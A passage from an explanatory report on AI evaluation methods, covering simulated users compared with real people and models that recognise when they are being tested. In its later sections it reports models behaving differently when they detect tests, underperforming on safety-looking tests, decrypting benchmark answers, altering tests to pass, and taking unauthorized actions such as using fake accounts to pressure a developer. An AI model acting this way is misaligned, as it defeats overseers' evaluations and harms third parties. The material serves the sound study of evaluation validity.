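The same correction works when a simulator supplies the environment instead of the rating, if each real trial has a matching simulated trial. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested robot arms that pick up an object and put it on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. They ran the same robot software on each real object and on its model, from matching starting positions.

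Badithela and colleagues combined 60 paired trials with hundreds of extra simulated ones and obtained intervals as narrow as those from a larger number of real trials alone. This saved over 25% of the real trials for one control program, whose real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.72, and over 20% for another, with a correlation of 0.59. By the 1 − ρ² rule, the largest possible savings were 52% and 35%. Giving the simulator full weight and using intervals that are valid even for small samples both reduced the saving.

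For the second program, the intervals had almost stopped narrowing after 500 extra simulations. Even with 50,000, the differences between the 60 real trials and their simulated twins limited how narrow the intervals could get.

The second program started from four positions, one of which was harder than the rest both in the simulator and in the real world. When the researchers dropped that position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator's results separated the hard position from the easy ones but did not predict which objects would cause trouble within the easy ones. A team that measures a simulator's accuracy on a mix of easy and hard cases may therefore overestimate its accuracy on cases that are all similar.

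### Good ratings of the wrong cases

All these methods assume that the calibration sample resembles the items the team wants to know about. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that prediction-powered inference can become biased when it doesn't. They recommend an older correction from medical testing, which solves the flag-rate formula above for the true rate:

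true failure rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the judge flags 8.4% of chats, the shop's estimate is (8.4 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 4%. A calibration sample with too many failures doesn't distort this, as long as the judge catches the same share of failures and wrongly flags the same share of good replies in both sets. Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this advantage with pairs of answers in which the first was better about half the time, using calibration samples in which that share was 30% or 70%. Their own method was off by 0.14, while the older correction's bias stayed below 0.007. But when the two sets matched, the older correction's typical error was more than three times that of their method.

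Neither correction changes which chats the judge and the staff have read. If all 10,000 chats had come from simulated customers, the shop would measure a 2% failure rate even with perfect human ratings, although the rate with real customers is 4%.

Weighting can sometimes correct this. Suppose the agent fails 1% of calm customers and 11% of angry ones. If 10% of simulated customers are angry, the overall failure rate is 2%. But 30% of real customers are angry, and counting each group in its real proportion gives 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 11% = 4%. The shop needs real records to find the 30%, and the agent has to fail simulated angry customers as often as real ones. If the simulator never produces an angry customer, weighting can't supply the missing chats, and hiring more people to rate the existing chats won't reveal those failures.

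## Simulated users compared with real people

The most direct way to find out what a simulated user leaves out is to replace it with a real person and keep the task and the AI system the same. Three research groups published such experiments in 2026, two on customer service and one on medical advice.

### Customers who cooperate too much

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared human and simulated customers on τ-bench, a set of 165 airline and retail tasks in which a language model normally plays the customer. The customer has a goal, such as returning a purchase, and the agent has a database and a set of rules. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the agent and recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers, with three conversations per task.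 They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

People wrote short messages and gave details only when asked. About 29% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used polite words in 49% of its messages, while people used them in 15%. In a task about returning an air purifier, the human participant typed only a name and zip code, had to try again after an error, and later could not say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full, friendly sentences and finished the task in three.

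If simulated customers always supply the details at the start, a test never shows what the agent does when two orders could match the request. An agent that guesses would pass the test, and after release it would sometimes cancel or refund the wrong order.

Simulated customers also reacted differently when a conversation went wrong. In one airline task, the human participant rejected a proposed change and then wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologized and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just described as a different trip. A team counting unauthorized changes would see the simulated customer's permission in the transcript and conclude that the agent had behaved properly.

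The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people. Most of the general-purpose simulators produced higher completion rates, up to 77.8%. At that rate, the agent fails about two-fifths less often than it did with people. A team that required 70% success and relied on that simulator would release an agent that doesn't meet the requirement with real people.

A simulated user's second role is to rate the service. People filled in a survey after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about the same conversations. It rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for overall performance. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so a team can't correct its ratings by subtracting the same amount from each one.

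The program's verdicts also differed from people's. Participants considered the task a success in 71% of the conversations that the program failed, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it passed. Either the participants or the program could be wrong in these cases. Customers may believe an agent that incorrectly reports a refund, and auditors have found mistakes in τ-bench's own answers. Given this disagreement, the 63.6% measures what happened in the database and is a poor guide to how satisfied the customers were.

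Zhou and colleagues combined six comparisons into an index of how closely a simulator resembles people. Four concern how it talks, one its ratings, and one the agent's success rate. The last column below shows the success-rate comparison separately, as the average gap between the agent's success with the simulator and with people across five levels of task difficulty.

| Who played the customer | Resemblance to people (0–100) | Average error in the agent's success rate |
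|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 92.7 | 8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 12 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 11 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 10 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8 points |

More capable models did not reliably behave more like people. GPT models improved, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Developers train assistants to be clear, patient and helpful, and few customers behave that way. The study predates today's strongest models, but its results give little reason to expect those models to simulate customers better merely because they are more capable.

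The table also shows that talking like a person and predicting what happens to people are separate abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 28th of the 31 models for overall resemblance and first for predicting the agent's success rate, where it did as well as a second group of people. (The best of 31 noisy scores is partly luck, so it might do worse on a new set of tasks.)

### One simulated customer for everyone

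In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues asked whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They used GPT-4o as the agent and selected 18 retail tasks from τ-bench by difficulty. To measure difficulty, they ran each task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. This selection set the average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. The human participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each completed four tasks.

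The agent's overall success rate with American participants was 45.2%, close to 50%, but the simulation had larger errors in both directions on particular groups of tasks. On tasks that had failed every time in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%. A team relying on the simulation might keep the agent away from requests it can sometimes handle and let it take on others where it fails more often than not.

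Part of the first error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 31% has about a one in six chance of failing five times in a row, so even a perfect simulator would look too pessimistic about tasks chosen because they failed every time. This doesn't explain the error on the moderate tasks. Simulated customers succeeded about 68% of the time over all 115 retail tasks, so chance in the sorting should have made the 60% figure too low.

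The errors also depended on who the participants were. The US sample consisted of white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

| Customer | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulation across difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50.0% | – |
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 12 points |
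| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20 points |
| The same two groups, aged 55 and over | 52.1% and 33.4% | 15 and 21 points |

The simulated average was almost exact for the first group and 11 points too high for the second. The difference between the dialect groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The cause of this difference is uncertain because the groups differed in more than dialect. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers also had only 22 people. Among participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

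A simulator that always plays much the same customer can't reveal such a disparity. An overseer who sees a 50% success rate has no reason to suspect that one group of customers gets much worse service, and could approve the agent for everyone.

Simulated customers can also lead a team to fix the wrong thing. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people, and judged who had caused each failure. With simulated customers, the agent alone was responsible for 49% of the failures and the customer for 40%. With people, the agent was responsible for 24% and the customer for 62%, often because the customer had misunderstood something or only partly followed through on a request. A team that saw only the simulated failures might train the agent to carry out instructions more accurately. The real failures suggest that the agent should also check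 whether the customer has understood and has mentioned everything they need.

The choice of simulator also mattered. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the same agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who tested two versions of an agent with different simulators could mistake the simulators' effect for an improvement in the agent.

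### Patients who leave out what matters

The third experiment studied decisions with more serious consequences. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being a patient in one of ten scenarios written by doctors. Participants decided what level of care they needed, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Most completed two scenarios. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website.

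Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient.

| Who used the chatbot | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the model read the scenario itself) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. A simulation without a control group could not have shown this, because a simulated patient has no usual way of looking things up.

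Information got lost when participants described the scenario to the model, and again when they chose among its suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, well below their score when they read the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the missing symptoms never came up later. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions, about a third of which were correct, and the conditions participants chose were correct only slightly more often.

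One scenario described bleeding around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one added that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

A patient who doesn't know that a sudden onset is a warning sign has little reason to mention it. The simulated patient was told to have no medical knowledge and to use everyday language, but its prompt contained the whole scenario and, as a language model, it had learned how people describe symptoms to doctors. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) reports that simulated patients gave polite, structured and medically coherent replies in tests, and this one probably did too. A well-organized account of the symptoms gives the chatbot much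 of what it needs. A developer who wanted at least half of users to identify a relevant condition would approve the chatbot because 60.7% of simulated users did so, although fewer than 35% of real people did.

The simulation revealed more than half of the drop from 94.9%, enough to have alerted a developer who had tested the model only on its own, but it revealed none of the drop in choosing the right level of care.

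The simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios would cause trouble. On level of care, for every 10 points better the simulated patients did on a scenario, people did only 2 to 3 points better, depending on the model. On naming conditions, there was no relationship. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all correct or all incorrect about the level of care, while people's answers varied. A developer choosing where to add a warning would therefore have learned little from the simulation about which illnesses patients were most likely to underestimate. With only ten scenarios per model, the estimates are imprecise, and the one for GPT-4o users is compatible with a relationship almost twice as strong.

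Bean and colleagues collected their human data between August and October 2024, so the 34.5% should not be taken as an estimate for current chatbots. Newer models know more medicine and may ask better questions, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with people and current models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on written questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated the urgency, and the researchers concluded that the results did not establish that patients could safely use the models unsupervised. The question writers had already chosen which details to include, so this kind of test skips the step where Bean's participants first lost information, which was describing the case to the chatbot.

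Evidence about how patients act on a chatbot's advice is also scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published research, found ten studies on assessing symptoms and managing one's own care. These studies relied mainly on what people said they thought or did, along with checks of the chatbots' answers.

### Whether better simulators solve the problem

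Simulator developers can reply that these experiments tested crude simulators and that they can train or calibrate better ones. Some evidence supports this. *SWE-Together* (2026) tested a simulated user for coding agents by showing four people pairs of coding sessions and asking which session had the real user. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that, across 909 conversations about math tutoring and writing documents, ratings from specially trained simulators were closer to people's ratings than those from ordinary models given a prompt.

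Neither result shows that the simulator would predict how often an agent fails. The simulators in the second study rated conversations that people had already held, so their own behavior as users didn't affect the outcome. The coding sessions don't show it either, because a simulator can sound convincing and still make a task too easy. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was among the models most like people, but it was one of the worst at predicting the agent's success.

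In *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of how chatbots can respond to health misinformation, human raters checked whether each simulated user matched its assigned level of health literacy and strength of belief. A simulator could pass this check by following its instructions, even if real people with those traits behave differently.

Simple fixes to simulated users have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real people. But it showed even less emotion than before, expressed too much uncertainty, and its average error in the agent's success rate rose from 18 to 29 points. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to be less polite, its results moved closer to those of African American Vernacular English speakers and Indian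 participants but further from those of Standard American English speakers. Giving it an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indian participants by 8 points, but using Kenyan names and Nairobi increased the error for Kenyans by 9.

A harsher simulator isn't necessarily more accurate either. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, simulators trained on real users' messages substantially lower assistants' apparent performance and expose weaknesses that cooperative simulators miss. But when Zhou and colleagues tried four models trained to imitate users or human behavior, the agent's success rate fell below its rate with real people, which they attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions. One of the simulators, UserLM-8B, sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Such failures lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to how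 it treats customers.

### Whether the ranking survives

A simulator that gets every success rate wrong can still rank two agents correctly if it overestimates both equally, but overly cooperative simulated customers may raise one agent's rate more than the other's. Suppose the shop is choosing between a quick agent, which acts on the customer's first message, and a careful one, which asks for any missing information. The quick agent handles 90% of requests correctly if the first message is complete and 30% if it isn't. The careful agent handles 80% correctly in both cases.

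| | First messages that are complete | Quick agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers | 90% | 84% | 80% |
| Real customers | 40% | 54% | 80% |

The quick agent does better in the simulation but would mishandle almost half of real requests. Weighting the simulated results by the real share of complete messages would rank the agents correctly, but the shop would first have to know to correct for this habit.

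There is little direct evidence on whether simulated users rank agents correctly. Each of the two customer-service studies tested only one agent with real people. Zhou and colleagues repeated some simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that the order of the simulators stayed much the same, but no people talked to that agent, so the comparison doesn't show whether a simulator would rank the two agents correctly.

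An assistant trained with a simulated user can adapt to that simulator's habits, and the simulator can then rank it too highly. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers trained an assistant in conversations with a language model that played the user. The trained assistant scored higher with that simulator than the original did, but people preferred it only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. A second assistant, trained with a simulator that had learned from real users, won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original. The second result is the best evidence for improving simulators, because it shows a benefit to people. The first is a reason not to use the same simulator both to develop an agent and to approve it.

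Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) likewise recommends simulated patients as a cheap stage before costly human studies. This is a reasonable use of simulated users if the team then tests several agents with people, because testing only the agent that ranks highest in simulation would exclude the careful agent.

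### Participants are a proxy too

The people in all three experiments were role-playing. They did not actually have a parcel to return or a headache, and Bean's participants received £2.25 each. Like the paid participant in the earlier refund example, they had less at stake than real customers and patients, so their results may differ.

The direction of the error is hard to predict. A real customer who has lost money may be angrier and less cooperative than a participant, which would make the agent's true success rate lower. But a participant has to work from a page of instructions describing what someone else wants, while a real customer usually knows what they want without instructions. Some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues attributed to the customer may have happened because a participant overlooked part of the page. A patient in sudden pain may describe it more fully than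 someone reading about it, or may be too frightened to answer questions. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios left out this urgency and stress.

Quality checks can make a sample of real people more like simulated users. Zhou and colleagues used a model judge to remove conversations in which the participant had not played the role well enough or had filled in the survey carelessly. This is sensible in a study that compares people and models on the same tasks. But when a researcher reviewed 51 of the conversations, they found 6 of the 15 that the judge had rejected acceptable. If the judge tended to reject terse or distracted people, the remaining participants were more cooperative than the group originally recruited.

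This objection limits what the experiments can establish about real users, but the simulators still failed to reproduce what the participants did on the same tasks. A simulator's errors and the effects of role-playing might cancel out, leaving the simulator closer to real customers than the participants were. A team would need real customers to find that out. It seems unlikely for politeness and forgiveness, the simulator habits that most plausibly inflated success, because people with their own money at stake have little reason to be more polite or forgiving than people paid to pretend.

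Teams with a system already in use can check both participants and simulators against its real users. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a simulator for testing medical chatbots. Staff at organizations that run a hearing program in South Africa, a diabetes coaching service in Kenya and a breathing-problem screening program in India helped base the simulated patients on the people they serve. With patients' permission, a service like these could also give participants and simulators requests from its own records and compare how often each leaves out a symptom that the real patient eventually mentioned. For a retail agent, a team could start by comparing how often customers, participants and simulators give an order number in the first message.

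## Models that recognise synthetic tests

The comparisons with human participants measured how simulated customers differ from people, but not whether the AI agent noticed the difference. An agent that notices might treat simulated customers differently, much as the digital organisms in Avida evolved to perform worse in their test environment.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so or acts on it. A model may be able to tell a test from real use when shown a transcript and asked. It may also mention the test unasked in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Neither means that the test changes its behaviour, because a model can remark that a request looks like a test and then answer as it would have anyway.

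*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined whether six open models' internal activity distinguishes tests from real use, whether their output mentions a test, and whether steering changes their behaviour. Steering here means strengthening or weakening, while a model runs, the pattern of internal activity associated with being in a test. The three results did not agree. In one family of models, the internal distinction existed before any training as an assistant, grew while the models learned from example answers, and then stayed level, but the effects of steering kept growing at every later stage.

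### How recognition biases a test

The argument that evaluation awareness biases synthetic tests has five premises:

1. Synthetic tests contain signs that distinguish them from real use.
2. Models can detect those signs.
3. A model that detects a test behaves differently.
4. The difference makes the model look safer than it is.
5. Running more tests of the same kind leaves the error in place.

A short formula shows how they fit together. Let a be the share of tests that a model takes for tests, and b the share of real cases that it takes for tests. Suppose it fails in a share t of the cases it takes for tests and a share u of the cases it takes for real. If tests and real cases are otherwise alike, the measured failure rate is a·t + (1 − a)·u and the real one is b·t + (1 − b)·u. Subtracting gives

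bias = (a − b) · (t − u)

Suppose a coding agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 2% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 10% of those it classifies as real. It classifies 95% of tests correctly and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. The team will measure a failure rate of 2.4%, but the rate in real use will be 9.6%. Running more tests won't close this gap, because neither rate depends on the number of tests.

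The bias is zero if suspicion doesn't change the model's behavior. It is also zero if the model suspects real cases as often as tests. Igor Ivanov, who designs such tests, therefore argues that it is acceptable for a model to constantly expect to be tested, provided it can't tell which cases are tests.

### Signs that models can detect

Early in 2025, *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* compared models' judgements of how realistic 198 chats and agent sessions looked with the researchers' own ratings. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation was about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agent sessions. Multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test in chats, while typing errors made a chat seem real. In agent sessions, placeholder file names and simplified tools suggested a test. Models sometimes also remarked that a user was too formal, so simulated customers who write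 in full, polite sentences may reveal that they are part of a test.

The ability has since spread. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. The finding came from the lab Neo Research, and *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that could recognise the tests.

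*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each complete transcript and classified it as a test or as production (real use of the released product). A monitor searched the chain of thought for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the answer. The alignment tests covered scheming and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). The capability tests covered mathematics, coding and question answering.

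| Transcripts | Classified as a test | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Alignment tests | 98.9–100% | 1.20–26.80% | 61.87–76.03% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | None detected | 0.84% or more |
| Replayed conversations | Within 2.6× of production | Within 2.6× of production | Within 2.6× of production |

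The copy of GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every alignment test but said so in at most about a quarter of them. An overseer who only searches the reasoning for such statements could therefore badly underestimate how often the model recognises a test.

The figures near 100% also need careful interpretation. The classifications rested largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, and it hardly matters whether a model recognises a competition mathematics problem as a test. A model that answers correctly when asked whether it is being tested may also not have reasoned about this during the task. The metagaming figures are more worrying because they come from the model's own reasoning during the task. The monitors also judged more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations that such reasoning had affected the model's decisions.

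Models can also mistake real use for a test. The production conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. According to a comment on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, an online post about the study, models also mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, whether the session is real or simulated.

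### Experiments that suppress awareness

Researchers can check whether recognition changes behavior by keeping a test the same and weakening the model's awareness that it is being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of such an experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. Weakening one internal pattern that distinguishes tests from conversations moderately increased misaligned behavior and reduced mentions of tests. Weakening random patterns had much smaller effects, which makes it less likely that the intervention had simply damaged the model. But weakening other patterns associated with test awareness also had much smaller effects, so the result depends on which pattern the researchers choose.

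Anthropic repeated the exercise on Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that model's system card, reports that suppressing awareness made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. A team that wanted to correct its test results for awareness would therefore need a separate correction for each kind of failure.

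A cruder experiment is to tell a model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tried this with a honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. Adding one sentence that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered the rate to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

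The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the work tentative. If the result holds more widely, it undermines comparisons between models, which are often the most reliable results of synthetic tests. Fable 5.2's cheating rate is 23 points lower than its predecessor's without the added sentence and 46 points lower with it. A team whose tests were easy to recognise could therefore see twice as much improvement as one whose tests were not. Fable 5.2 cheated very little on most of the honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding benchmark with exploitable flaws.

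Anthropic's own measurements of evaluation awareness have also risen. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A transcript counts only if it contains internal signs of awareness that connect to a concrete choice the model makes.

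The same post criticizes the card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behavior. This omission is serious because readers learn that awareness influenced choices in many of the audits, but not whether the reported failure rates are too low or too high. The 43% might also be an underestimate, since Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

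### Which way the error points

The results for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2 fit the concern that models behave better when they recognise a test. In some of the studies that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes, models that mentioned a test also often behaved more safely. But the paper also cites steering experiments in which both the size and direction of the effect differed between models.

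The strongest evidence against a consistently flattering bias comes from OpenAI. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in production, when the agents came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

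Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective shifted the success rate in one direction and naming an incorrect one shifted it in the other, both substantially. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would respect in someone's real project.

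The bias from test recognition is harder to correct for if it can make a model look either better or worse. If recognition always made a model look better, a team could treat the measured failure rate as a minimum, and a failed test would be strong evidence against release. Otherwise, the team might hold back a model that would have behaved well with real users.

A model that behaves worse in scenarios it considers fictional is dangerous whenever it mistakes a real situation for a fictional one, so its misbehavior in those scenarios is still relevant to real use. GPT-5.2 took about one real conversation in 19 for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet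 access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The incidents do not establish that the false description caused the behavior.

Tests of capability can overstate or understate what a model can do. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web research benchmark and decrypted its answers, which makes a model look better at research than it is. A test for dangerous abilities can understate them if a model deliberately does badly. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which models showed less ability on tests that appeared to be about safety.

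### Why more of the same tests don't help

In 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to the model's system card, quoted in Willison (2025). The tests were extreme scenarios in which a model might commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Haiku's responses often stated that it was being tested. Because the group consisted of many similar variants of three basic scenarios, Anthropic expected that Haiku had also recognised the tests when its responses did not mention them. Dropping the transcripts that mentioned a test would not have solved the problem, and neither would writing more variants of the same scenarios.

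A dispute from October 2026 raises the same difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

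Newer models behaved better in the challenge. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Repeating the challenge can't settle this, because the models would be expected to behave well under either explanation. The two sides would need an experiment that changes the models' awareness of the test, or records of how the models behave in comparable situations in real use.

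### Making audits more realistic

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three remedies: limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, suppressing their awareness of being tested, and making test environments more like real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried the third in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They gave the auditor model in Petri, Anthropic's scenario tool, a library of real standing instructions, tools and code to copy or adapt.

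The "realism win rate" is how often a model judge, shown one audit transcript and one real transcript, wrongly picks the audit as more realistic. At 50%, the judge does no better than guessing. Judging one transcript at a time was less reliable because the judge sometimes labeled real coding sessions as tests with great confidence.

The main experiment used five scenarios with ten audits each. In every scenario, the auditor asked the model to repair some code and told it not to change the code's tests, one of which was impossible to pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the model under study and the judge. The real materials raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. If the judge could determine the answer in some pairs and chose at random in the rest, it could do so in about 91% of pairs without the real materials and about 34% with them. When the real materials were used, the judge cited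 the audit being "too clean" far less often, but cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often.

The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated by altering the tests. In a repeat with the older Sonnet 3.7, cheating rose slightly, but the error bars were wide.

This is some of the best evidence for the objection that recognizing a test often doesn't change a model's behavior, in which case the test can still give the right answer. Fable 5.1's small response to the added sentence is further evidence, as is a case in the notes on Mythos Preview. Readings of that model's internals indicated that it saw a request about an illegal online marketplace as a safety test, but it refused on what appeared to be genuine ethical grounds.

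But the objection may not hold for the next model. Kissane and colleagues note that behavior might change only when a model is almost certain that it is in a test, or almost certain that it isn't, and their audits may not have crossed either threshold. The finding that agents didn't react to simply being told about an evaluation has a similar weakness, because they may already have known. The jump between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 suggests that teams should measure the effect again for each version.

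Real materials helped much less when the situation was suspicious. In one scenario, the model learned that a newer version would replace it and had a chance to prevent its own shutdown. Even with real materials, the win rate was near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it further to 19.3%. The judge also rated real conversations about harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary ones. For a set of chat scenarios, giving the auditor examples of real users' messages made the messages it wrote barely more convincing.

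Williams and colleagues produced more convincing tests than Petri by starting from real sessions and simulating only the tools. A judge saw two endings to the same coding session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the tool simulator had the original session, the code and records of past tool responses. The comparison with Petri is loose, because the judges differed and both endings shared a real opening. It still suggests that keeping more of a test real prevents recognition more reliably than improving the simulated parts.

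### A model that waits for real use

Even a perfectly convincing test might fail to expose a model that behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is sure its actions are real. Brazilek and Ornament discuss this possibility under the name "deployment awareness". Such a model would treat every doubtful case as a test, so it wouldn't need to find signs of one.

The measurements for GPT-5.2 suggest that a model could often be confident that a conversation is real. Its copy mistook at most 1.1% of the traditional tests for real conversations and accepted about 95% of production conversations as real. Even if half of all its conversations were tests of those kinds, only about 1% of the ones it accepted as real would be tests. Nothing in the study suggests that GPT-5.2 used this ability to pick out real conversations. Brazilek and Ornament say that nobody has rigorously measured deployment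 awareness, partly because trying to measure it blurs the line between testing and real use.

They propose making real use look more like a test, so that a model can never be certain whether it is being tested. In the formula, this raises b instead of lowering a. It might deter a model from misbehaving, but it could also backfire with models like the six that did worse in tests. A trial with real users does not remove the problem either if the model is waiting for a condition that never arises in the trial, such as access to a particular system.

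## Replaying real conversations, and how quickly they go out of date

A replayed conversation looks almost the same as real use to a language model. That removes one source of error, but overseers also need to know whether failure rates in a replay match the rates after release. OpenAI tested this by forecasting how often its models would misbehave and comparing the forecasts with the observed rates.

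### From an old chat to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe deployment simulation in five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
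4. Fix the instructions for an automatic grader and count how often each kind of misbehavior occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

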